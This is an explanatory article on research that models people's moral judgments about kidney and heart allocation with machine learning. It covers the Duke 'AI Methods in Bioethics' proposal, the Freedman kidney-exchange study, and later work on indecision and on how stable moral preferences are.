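# Modeling Human Moral Judgments with AI: "AI Methods in Bioethics" and the Duke Kidney Allocation Studies

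## What did "AI Methods in Bioethics" propose?

Kidney allocation means deciding which patient receives a kidney when there are fewer kidneys than patients. Some 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026), while surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants there in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Many of those waiting depend on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues counted 3,743 adult candidates who left the waiting list in 2024 because they died and another 4,901 who had become too sick for a transplant.

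About 90% of American patients hoping for a kidney transplant have no living donor, according to Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini's *Choice and outcomes in deceased donor kidney assignment* (2021). They depend on the waiting list for kidneys from people who have died. When one becomes available, a national computer system lists the possible recipients by priority. The top patient's transplant team must quickly accept or decline, and if it declines, the offer moves to the next candidate, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Lentine and colleagues note that priority for kidneys depends mainly on how long the patient has had organ failure.

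A kidney exchange is a separate scheme for patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, give the example of a husband who wants to donate to his wife but has the wrong blood type, and a sister who has the same problem with her brother. If each donor is compatible with the other patient, the two pairs can trade kidneys. With many pairs in the pool, finding the best set of trades is too complex to do by hand, so exchanges use an algorithm. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, say that committees choose the weights that give some patients priority over others on an ad hoc basis.

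In both schemes, somebody has to decide which facts about a patient count and how much. For example, including race in estimates of kidney function had affected the waiting time of some candidates, and in January 2023 the national transplant network changed its policy to adjust for this. In 2024, Black candidates had the highest rate of transplants from deceased donors, which Lentine and colleagues link to the policy change.

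*AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) treated such design choices as work for bioethicists. It is a three-page commentary by two philosophers and a computer scientist, all then at Duke University. Bioethicists had already written a good deal about the problems that AI creates in medicine, such as threats to privacy and racial bias in software that identifies skin cancer. Skorburg and his colleagues asked whether AI could also improve bioethics itself, and were cautiously optimistic.

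### The three steps

The proposed method starts with a survey. Researchers ask experts and laypeople which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then remove duplicate answers and clarify vague wording until they have a usable list of morally relevant features (facts about a patient that people think should count).

Next, the researchers use the list to write pairwise comparisons, which are questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. They describe the patients so that the features conflict. In the commentary's example, Patient A is 34 years old, has two dependents and has a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. People may favor Patient A for being younger or having more dependents, or favor Patient B because of Patient A's drinking.

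A single answer to this question reveals little, because a respondent who picks A might do so for A's age, the extra dependent or both together. Respondents therefore work through many comparisons, and machine learning estimates which features drive their choices and how the features interact. The last step is to build models that predict what an individual or a group would choose, test them on new scenarios and improve them where they fail.

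Skorburg and colleagues see three benefits. Researchers could compare groups, and might find that doctors and hospital administrators have different values from patients and their communities. Hospitals could then bring their policies closer to the values of the people they serve. Better models would also help explain how people make medical decisions, which would be useful to anyone designing an allocation system.

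The most morally important benefit concerns gaps between what people say and what they do. Suppose respondents consistently say that race should not affect who gets a kidney, yet race sways their choices in the comparisons. The researchers would see this influence in the fitted model. Skorburg and colleagues would then change the model to ignore race, on the ground that this reflects the consensus. The finished model is meant to depart from people's behavior wherever it conflicts with a principle they share.

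This is a substantive decision, and the commentary does not argue for it. One could equally hold that people's choices are better evidence of what they value than their answers to abstract questions. The longer 2021 paper takes this view of weights. It argues that people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much each should matter, so researchers should infer the weights from choices. The model's features therefore come from stated opinions and their weights from choices. This is reasonable, though it assumes that people's stated principles are a more trustworthy guide than their choices to which features belong in the model.

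"AI Methods in Bioethics" is a commentary and contains no new data. It cites as evidence an early version of the kidney-exchange experiment by Freedman and colleagues and an unpublished survey. It suggests that the method could extend to other organs, hospital beds and clinicians' time, and it acknowledges limitations and difficulties without discussing any.

### Artificial Improved Democracy

Most of the reasoning is in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's 2021 paper, which was still forthcoming when the commentary appeared. They begin with a story a transplant surgeon told them. A phone call woke him at 3 a.m. to say that a car crash had killed a donor, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees work in better conditions, but their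 members are often short of time too, and they may defer to certain colleagues or slip into groupthink. A committee of experts may also have different values from the public, which pays for public hospitals.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace many of the public's bad moral judgments to ignorance, confusion and bias, along with forgetfulness, inattention and strong emotion. Their key claim is that most people already regard these as defects, since people criticize their opponents for them. Correcting a judgment for ignorance would therefore hold people to their own standards rather than a philosopher's.

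Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg borrow the idea of correcting people's judgments from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. In a 1972 death-penalty case, Marshall argued that Americans knew too little about capital punishment to judge it, and that they would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Scholars call this the Marshall hypothesis. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard it as confirmed, citing a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar. They conclude more generally that researchers can estimate what people would believe under better conditions as well as what they believe now. Applying this conclusion to kidney allocation extends it a long way, from one yes-or-no question to trade-offs among many features of two patients.

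A top-down approach to programming moral judgments into a computer starts from general principles and applies them to cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg object to this approach partly on practical grounds. A program that maximizes good consequences for everyone would need to know the long-run effects of each option on all people. Absolute rules are easier to program, but they give answers that most people reject, such as a ban on lying even to save a friend from a murderer. Bioethicists often prefer a short list of principles that can override one another, like respect for autonomy, beneficence and justice. These are too vague to program, and the list does not settle which principle takes priority when two conflict. The biggest problem is that somebody must choose the principles, and moral theorists disagree about them.

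A bottom-up approach derives the pattern in people's moral judgments from cases. In the version that "AI Methods in Bioethics" considers, perhaps 1,000 people each describe perhaps 100 moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong, then judge many of the problems that others wrote. The researchers train a neural network on 90% of the scenarios and test its predictions on the other 10%. They don't tell the network which categories matter. This avoids disputes over principles, but it requires an enormous amount of data because any word might help predict a judgment. The network might also predict that people will call an act wrong without revealing why, and a patient who is refused a kidney deserves to know the reason.

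"AI Methods in Bioethics" proposes a method that takes its categories from people's answers to surveys and its weights from machine learning. The paper calls the method a hybrid but admits that "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate. (Duke University's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the team's 2017–2018 project, labels the kidney work simply "bottom-up".) "Supervised bottom-up" does seem more accurate, because no moral theory supplies the list of features, although the researchers may add features that ethicists have proposed and respondents forgot. Using human categories means that the model needs less data and that a person can read it. If age predicts somebody's choices, for example, age may well be one of that person's reasons.

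Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg name the general method Artificial Improved Democracy, or AID. It has seven steps:

1. Ask ordinary people or experts to describe moral problems in some area.
2. Ask them which features are morally relevant.
3. Edit the features for clarity, redundancy and completeness.
4. Write scenarios in which the features conflict.
5. Ask which act is wrong in each conflict.
6. Extract a model for each individual.
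7. Improve the model by applying it to new scenarios.

Researchers could then correct the models for ignorance, confusion and partiality. "Democracy" refers to the public surveys, "improved" to the corrections, and "artificial" to the computer program that holds the result.

Steps 4 to 6 are difficult, partly because the number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features. Researchers can therefore study only a few features at a time and must pick the most informative questions. The team also doesn't expect moral considerations to simply add up. For example, having five children might count in a patient's favor, but might count for less or nothing if the patient was convicted of child abuse. The team's website also let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing, which helps show which differences between patients people consider too small to matter.

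### The ideal observer and the corrections

The corrections rest on the ideal observer tradition in moral philosophy, for which the 2021 paper cites a 1951 article by Roderick Firth. An ideal observer is an imagined judge who, for Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, must be informed, rational and impartial, and so free of the ignorance, confusion and bias they want to remove. They need to claim only that an ideal observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong, which is weaker than some philosophers' view that the disapproval makes it wrong. They allow that ideal observers might sometimes be mistaken. They think an AI that predicted how people would judge in ideal conditions could stand in for such an observer.

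To reduce bias, "AI Methods in Bioethics" proposed keeping race, religion, wealth and similar features out of the descriptions that respondents see. This is not enough, because other facts can carry the same information. A postal code, for example, correlates with both race and wealth. The paper therefore also proposed comparing how often Black and white patients get the kidney when their other features are equal, and adjusting the model if the rates differ. Because this check requires data on race, a system that corrects for racial bias cannot exclude race entirely, which complicates the commentary's simpler idea of dropping the feature.

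To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give respondents different amounts of information, from none to a great deal, and measure how their judgments shift. If someone changes their mind after learning a fact they consider relevant, the later judgment is presumably closer to their values. To correct for confusion, they would vary the complexity of the question, using patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a respondent gives a feature great weight when there are nine but not when there are three, the longer description may have confused them, or it may have supplied a context in which the feature does matter more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that the two are hard to tell apart. This seems to be the weakest of the corrections, since a researcher could mistake a considered judgment for confusion and remove it.

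They would also correct for the effects of question order and wording by predicting what people would say after seeing every version. People's answers also vary from day to day, and in later interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) found that participants can change their opinions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that they had "not tested all of" their experimental suggestions. They do not specify which ones they had tested, and the paper contains no results for any of them, whether varying the information, varying the complexity, or adjusting a model that treats racial groups differently. Their one relevant finding is that most survey respondents wanted race and similar features left out. This helps identify what to withhold but does not test whether withholding it removes the bias. They claim only that nothing in principle prevents researchers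 from gathering the information they would need.

### Advice for the surgeon

"AI Methods in Bioethics" illustrates its proposal with a surgeon called at 3 a.m. Before any emergency, he would judge hundreds of conflicts between hypothetical patients, and a model would learn from his answers. In the emergency, he would form his own view and then consult the model, which would predict what he would choose if he were not ignorant, confused or biased. If the prediction matched his view, he could be more confident, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to think again or, given time, to call the ethics committee. The surgeon would still decide, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would not hand the decision over completely "in the foreseeable future".

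The story doesn't fit ordinary American practice well, because the national system ranks the candidates and the transplant team accepts or declines a kidney for a particular patient. The model in the story is also not very democratic, since it learns from one surgeon. A model that informs hospital policy would have to combine many people's judgments, and "AI Methods in Bioethics" says only that there are several competing ways to do this and that it is unclear which is best. Some critics fear that relying on a moral AI would erode people's own moral skills. The paper replies that this danger is overblown and can be minimized, but it offers no evidence for either claim.

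### The survey of features

The preliminary findings come from a survey by Kenzie Doyle and colleagues at Duke. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe them, the answers fell into these groups:

| Respondents' view | Features |
|---|---|
| Should count, according to almost all | Urgency of need, time on the waiting list, likelihood of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant |
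| Should count, according to most | Smoking, drug abuse and alcohol abuse, before or after diagnosis |
| Disputed | Mental health, record of violent or non-violent crime, number of child or elderly dependents |
| Should not count, according to the vast majority | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |

The commentary and the longer paper both omit the number of respondents, the percentages and the wording of the questions, so readers cannot judge from them how broad the agreement was. Doyle and colleagues seem never to have published the survey. The 2020 commentary lists it as in preparation under the title "Which features of patients should determine who gets a kidney?", and the 2021 paper lists it as in progress under a different title. Neither title appears among the selected publications on Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's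 Duke University faculty page, which has entries up to November 2025, or among the outcomes Duke lists for the project.

In the closest published study, *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 525 people in the UK in June 2020 to name features that should and should not decide which COVID-19 patients get a ventilator. The features most often named as ones that should count were age (81%), general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%). Race (56%) and gender (45%) were most often named as ones that should not. The figures reflect what came to mind, so the 56% for race does not mean that the other 44% would take it into account, and only 4% proposed that it should count. The instructions used age as an example, which may have inflated its percentage.

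In a second survey, 505 people judged whether 30 of the features should count for a patient, against a patient or neither. The three that they most thought should count against a patient were a history of violent crime, needless exposure to infection and a low chance of survival. Chan and colleagues think policymakers may want to know such opinions, but do not claim that moral conclusions follow directly from them.

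Respondents to the kidney survey disagreed about whether some features should count, including criminal records and dependents, which appear in the commentary's example of Patients A and B. The commentary's rule for race, under which researchers remove a feature that respondents agree should not count, does not settle these cases. A model fitted to the respondents' combined choices may well give a disputed feature some weight unless somebody decides to remove it.

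## How were survey answers turned into a matching rule?

Freedman and colleagues used the method to turn survey answers into a working algorithm for a kidney exchange. They ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They published a first version of the study in 2018 and the full version in 2020.

To collect features, the researchers asked 100 people to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four facts about patients that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything the existing algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Age was the most common answer, with 80 mentions in favor of considering it and 10 against. Next were aspects of health that people think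 patients can control, such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and then general health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Dependents were fourth (18 to 5), and criminal record had 9 mentions in favor and 4 against.

Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three, so dependents and criminal records never reached the later stages. People may have left out a feature because they didn't think of it, so a low count doesn't show that they considered it irrelevant. Freedman and colleagues concede that 30 people might have said yes to criminal record if asked directly. The instructions also used age as their example, which probably raised its count. The group's 2022 UK ventilator survey, which tested this step outside transplantation, had the same limitations.

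### From 28 questions to eight scores

The researchers then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The drinking took place before the diagnosis, since drinking afterward disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients, who can be paired in 28 ways.

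A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs in random order, choosing each time which patient should get a single kidney. Half saw the two patients in reversed positions on the screen, in case position affected the answers. This produced 8,092 choices.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
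| 2 | 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

"Chosen" is the share of its comparisons that a profile won. Respondents held heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer in remission, since profile 3 was chosen more often than profile 2, and profile 7 more often than profile 6.

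The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each profile *i* has a score *pᵢ*, and the model predicts how often people will choose *i* over *j*:

P(*i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

For profile 1 against profile 3, this gives 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.236), or about 81%. For profile 3 against profile 2, it gives 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could set the top score to 1 and scale the rest to match.

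The model fits all 28 pairs with eight scores, so it usually cannot match them exactly. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients. If 63% of people choose *a* over *b* and 58% choose *b* over *c*, a Bradley-Terry model implies that about 70% should choose *a* over *c*, because the odds multiply. If the real figure is 72%, no set of scores matches all three percentages exactly. The fitted scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 59% and 71%.

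The paper does not report how closely the real scores match the answers to each of the 28 questions, or test the scores on new questions. The scores reproduce the overall percentages in the table, but a fitted Bradley-Terry model does that automatically when everyone judges every pair.

Fitting one model to everyone's answers also combines the respondents' judgments without first modeling any individual. The later AID method would model individuals first. The predicted 81% could mean that four people in five always favor the healthier patient, or that each person favors that patient only some of the time. Profiles 1 and 3 differ only in the skin cancer, so some of the other 19% may have thought it irrelevant and picked at random because they had to choose someone.

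A score reflects how reliably people choose a patient, not how much more they think that patient matters. Nearly everyone would take ten dollars over nine, so a Bradley-Terry model would give ten dollars a far higher score, though it is worth only slightly more. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two profiles. Profile 1's score is more than four times profile 3's, but that does not mean saving a patient with profile 1 is four times as important.

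### Breaking ties

A kidney exchange has to choose among sets of trades, and Freedman and colleagues describe this choice as a network problem. Each point is a pair made up of a patient and their incompatible donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a possible set of trades. Exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs because all the operations in a loop must happen at once. Otherwise, a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which begin with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

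Each pair can be in only one loop, so the algorithm must find the best combination of loops that don't overlap. When loops of three are allowed, no known method guarantees a quick answer for every large pool. Exchanges use integer programming, a standard technique for optimizing yes-or-no decisions.

The adapted algorithm solves the problem twice:

1. It treats all patients as equal and finds the largest number who can receive a kidney, called *Q*.
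2. It considers only the solutions in which at least *Q* patients receive a kidney, and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose a pool contains one patient with blood type A, whose donor has type B, and two patients with type B, whose donors have type A. The type A patient can trade donors with either of the others, so one type B patient must go without a kidney. A standard algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. If one is profile 3 and the other is profile 5, the adapted algorithm picks profile 3, the 30-year-old. It always picks a loop of three pairs over a loop of two, whatever the scores.

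Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they never asked respondents to weigh numbers of patients, such as whether to save two patients with profile 1 or three with profile 2. The scores of profiles 2 to 8 add up to about 0.48, less than the score of profile 1 alone, so an algorithm that maximized the total score would save one patient with profile 1 rather than seven patients, one with each of the other profiles. Nothing in the survey suggests that respondents wanted this.

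### The simulations

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of the tie-breaking by simulating an exchange in which pairs arrived and left each day. They based the pool on the US exchange where they could and on the general population otherwise. Real matches often fall through because of late medical problems or a surgeon's refusal, so each simulated match had a 50% chance of going ahead. They ran 20 five-year simulations under each rule.

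Both rules matched about 62% of pairs. The rates could have differed, because each choice of whom to match changes who is left in the pool for later matches. Under the standard rule, the rate was about the same for all eight profiles. Under the adapted rule, patients with profile 1 got a match nearly twice as often as those with profile 8. Profiles 2 and 3 also gained, while 6 and 7 lost.

Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Other pairs found matches at high rates under either rule. The patients who would lose from the policy are therefore those with low scores who already had trouble finding a kidney. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts for or against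 the policy.

They also replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 for profile 1 down to 0.993 for profile 8. The results barely changed, and other weights in the same order also made little difference. This is useful because there are doubts about what the size of a score means. The size probably mattered little because most ties come down to a choice between two patients, as in the blood-type example, and then only the order counts. It could still matter when two patients compete with two others. The original scores favor a patient with profile 1 and a patient with profile 8 over two patients with profile 3, while the evenly spaced weights favor the two patients with profile 3. Such cases seem to have been too rare to affect the totals.

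If only the order matters, though, the statistical model adds little here, because counting how often people chose each profile gives the same order, as the table shows. The model would be more useful if there were too many features for anyone to judge every pair of profiles, or if a system weighed a patient's priority against the number of transplants. In the second case the sizes would matter, and the simulations give no reason to trust them.

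Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. A real system would need to distinguish more than two ages, and its designers should consult patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public. Those making the judgments should also have access to expert advice on questions like the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The study does show, as the paper claims, that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to building such a system.

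### Comparing outcomes instead of patients

A more basic objection is that the survey asks the wrong kind of question. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends. Whether to favor a 30-year-old is a decision about how to run the system, but people presumably care about what the system achieves, such as how many years of life it adds and how many patients die waiting. On this view, people should compare results, and a computer should work out which patients to choose. The distinction comes from a 2015 paper on kidney exchange by John Dickerson, who also co-wrote the Freedman study, and Tuomas Sandholm, who co-wrote the 2026 paper.

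Zilberstein and colleagues tried this for heart transplants. Respondents saw two hypothetical versions of the US system and either chose the one they preferred or said it was too close to call. In one question, Option B added 10.4 years of life per donated heart, compared with 9.7 under Option A, and 692 fewer people died waiting each year. But it gave transplants to 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6% under Option A. The options also differed in how many patients got a heart within a year, how many hard-to-match patients got one, and how far the hearts traveled.

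The model assumes that a person values a system by multiplying each of the six results by a fixed weight and adding the products. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the software chooses the next question to narrow down those that remain. After at most 30 questions, the software switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to bring the estimate within a set distance of the person's true weights if the answers are consistent. The 26 people who finished answered an average of about 40 questions.

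They then answered ten more questions as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. A more generous scoring, which also counts a prediction as correct if the model rated the other option higher by a small margin (up to 0.1), gives 91.2%. Thirteen people explained some of their answers in writing. The researchers also gave these explanations to large language models, which predicted those people's answers no better than the weights did.

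On average, respondents gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least to travel distance (0.04). They disagreed considerably. For example, the weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy on data from early 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the rest of the year. It achieved 0.95 of the value that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, while the current US policy achieved 0.66. Most of the improvement comes from pursuing years of life, since a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain reached 0.92 without the survey weights. The simulation and the new policy both rely on statistical estimates of those years, so errors in the estimates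 could make the policy look better than it is.

The sample is a poor basis for national policy. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Comparing six statistics at a time is evidently harder than choosing between two patients.

The objection is reasonable when applied to Freedman and colleagues' study. Their respondents chose between two people without knowing that the burden would fall mainly on patients with hard-to-match blood types, and might have answered differently if they had known. The researchers also set the system's most important goal, maximizing the number of transplants, without asking respondents about it.

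But comparing outcomes also misses some of the reasons behind people's judgments. Someone may favor the younger patient because they will probably live longer, and a measure of life years captures that reason. Someone who gives a heavy drinker lower priority may think that people bear some responsibility for their own illness, and none of the six outcomes reflects this view. The researchers and clinical experts chose those outcomes, so respondents could not add one. A study could combine the approaches by asking the public which outcomes matter before asking them to compare systems.

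### The official version

The US transplant system has its own method for turning values into scores, called continuous distribution. The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) approved the framework for all organs in December 2018. It gives each candidate points for factors such as medical urgency, biology and the ease of getting the organ to them, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024). The total score replaces hard boundaries between categories, under which a candidate just outside a category could fall behind everyone in it.

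To help set the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s. Participants decide which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should matter more if all else is equal. In the method's standard form, they also say how much more, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. For lungs, UNOS, the contractor that runs the matching system, first analyzed thousands of past allocations to find the preferences built into the old policy. It then used the analytic hierarchy process to help the transplant community reconsider those preferences.

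This asks people for weights more directly than Freedman and colleagues did. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would infer weights from choices, and would expect people to be bad at stating them directly. The kidney exercise came closer to their approach. OPTN (2022) described the attributes as patient profiles, and 431 people took part between January and March 2022. Zilberstein and colleagues' objection applies to both versions, although the official attributes do serve further goals. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, explains that they measure progress toward five goals, including reducing deaths on the waiting list and improving long-term survival.

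Only lungs have a continuous distribution policy in force. HRSA (2026), the federal health agency that oversees the network, announced in May that OPTN's board had changed the weights in the lung score by emergency action. The change was meant to make lungs easier to place and reduce how far they travel. A broader update was open for public comment until July 3. HRSA mentioned no new survey of values in the announcement. Respondents in the heart study gave travel distance the lowest weight, though the sample was small and the study was about a different organ.

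For hearts, OPTN held a values exercise in early 2024, but in July 2025 its heart committee learned that HRSA had paused the work "until further notice". Members complained that the decision lacked transparency, that years of work could go to waste, and that solutions designed for kidneys might not suit hearts (OPTN, 2025). According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), HRSA ordered the pause after reviewing cases in which organs went to patients out of the official order. The report does not list the organs affected, but the proposed remedies include a new procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, so the pause almost certainly covers kidneys too.

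After town hall meetings in April and May, HRSA (2026) said it expected broader policy work to resume once it had awarded a contract to support the committees. HRSA's August update (2026) does not mention continuous distribution. More than four years after the kidney exercise, its results do not appear to have changed how the network ranks patients waiting for a kidney.

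## Do the models capture how people judge?

Freedman and colleagues made every respondent choose between two patients and asked each person each question only once. A model fitted to these answers is a good guide to what people think only if they really prefer one patient and would give the same answer if asked again. The Duke group and its collaborators have since tested both assumptions and found that neither holds very well.

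### Flipping a coin

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. The other group, of 62 people, could also choose to flip a coin, and did so 30% of the time.

The more popular patient in each question got 83% of the votes when people had to choose, but 77% when they could opt for a coin flip and each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. These figures should match if people are indecisive only when two options seem about equal, as researchers often assume, because people forced to choose would then pick at random. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%, which doesn't match the forced choices either. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), though a test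 on pooled votes treats one person's 15 answers as independent and so overstates the certainty.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin picked the popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose. They had a preference but would rather not have acted on it. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. A tie-breaking rule like Freedman and colleagues' would favor the lighter drinker every time.

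How researchers treat indecision can change who wins. In an imaginary vote, X beats Y by 10 to 6 when everyone must choose. When the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people abstain. Splitting those 7 votes equally makes Y the winner, by 8.5 to 7.5.

McElfresh and colleagues then turned several possible reasons for indecision into models. Each assumes that a person gives every patient a utility, *u*, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features. The person then has a score, *S*, for each possible response: patient 1, patient 2 or the coin (0). Higher scores make a response more likely:

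P(*r*) = e^*Sᵣ* / (e^*S₀* + e^*S₁* + e^*S₂*)

In the Min-δ model, the score for each patient is that patient's utility minus the other's, and the score for the coin is a personal threshold, λ. With λ at 0.5, someone who sees the patients as equal flips a coin 45% of the time. If one patient's utility is higher by 1, the rate falls to 35%. The other models use different scores for the coin or the patients.

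To compare the models, the researchers asked 132 new people 40 questions each, with the option to choose a coin flip. They set aside 26 people who never chose it, then fitted each model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half.

| Reason for indecision | Model | When the person tends to flip a coin | People it fitted best (of 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Min-δ | The patients seem about equal | 29 |
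| Difference | Max-δ | One patient seems much more deserving | 11 |
| Desirability | Max-U | Both patients have a strong claim | 22 |
| Desirability | Min-U | Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| Conflict | Dom | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A small neural network fitted another 30 people best, but it did slightly worse than random guessing for the median person, probably because it had only 20 answers to learn from. The standard model without a specific theory of indecision was best for five people, and random choice was best for one. These counts are rough because 20 answers are not many for choosing among eight models, but Min-δ, which is closest to the usual assumption, was best for only about a quarter of the people.

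Another 132 people answered the same questions without the option to flip a coin. Min-δ and Max-δ explain indecision in opposite ways, but they fitted these people's answers equally well at the median, so forced choices apparently reveal little about why someone hesitates.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated six kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 people in one study and 82 in another. On questions that divided the participants, people gave an answer other than their usual one 10–18% of the time on average. When the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain few of the inconsistent answers.

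In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons between patients, over up to two weeks. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out.

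Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The easiest had seven features favoring one patient and one favoring the other, while the hardest had four favoring each. On average, people gave an answer other than their usual one 6–20% of the time, and more often on the harder questions.

The researchers measured response stability, the share of repeated presentations of one question on which a person gives their most frequent answer. This share can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered at random would average about 66% over six presentations, so a stability of 80% indicates less consistency than it might seem to.

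Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to only 60 answers will inevitably disagree somewhat, and inconsistent answers will also make them differ, but sampling error alone would not explain why agreement fell with time.

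The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people with stable answers and stable models tended to start with a few features and rely increasingly on the most important one. The 153 who were unstable on both used many features and kept changing how much each one counted. The remaining 104 were stable on one measure only.

Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors than the individual models for every group. Predictions for the doubly unstable people also got worse over later questions in three of four tests.

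Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. The 76% accuracy in Zilberstein and colleagues' heart-transplant survey is hard to interpret because some of the errors may come from respondents answering inconsistently.

A harder problem is deciding which changes a model should follow. Suppose someone considers six features in the first session and two in the last. They may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide. But the earlier answers are better if the person was tired of the survey and taking shortcuts by the end. The choices could be identical in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and need to know people's reasons. AID's planned correction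 for confusion faces the same difficulty.

### What people say about their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about those reasons between January and July 2024. Each person imagined serving on a hospital committee, discussed which features should count and explained their choices in three comparisons.

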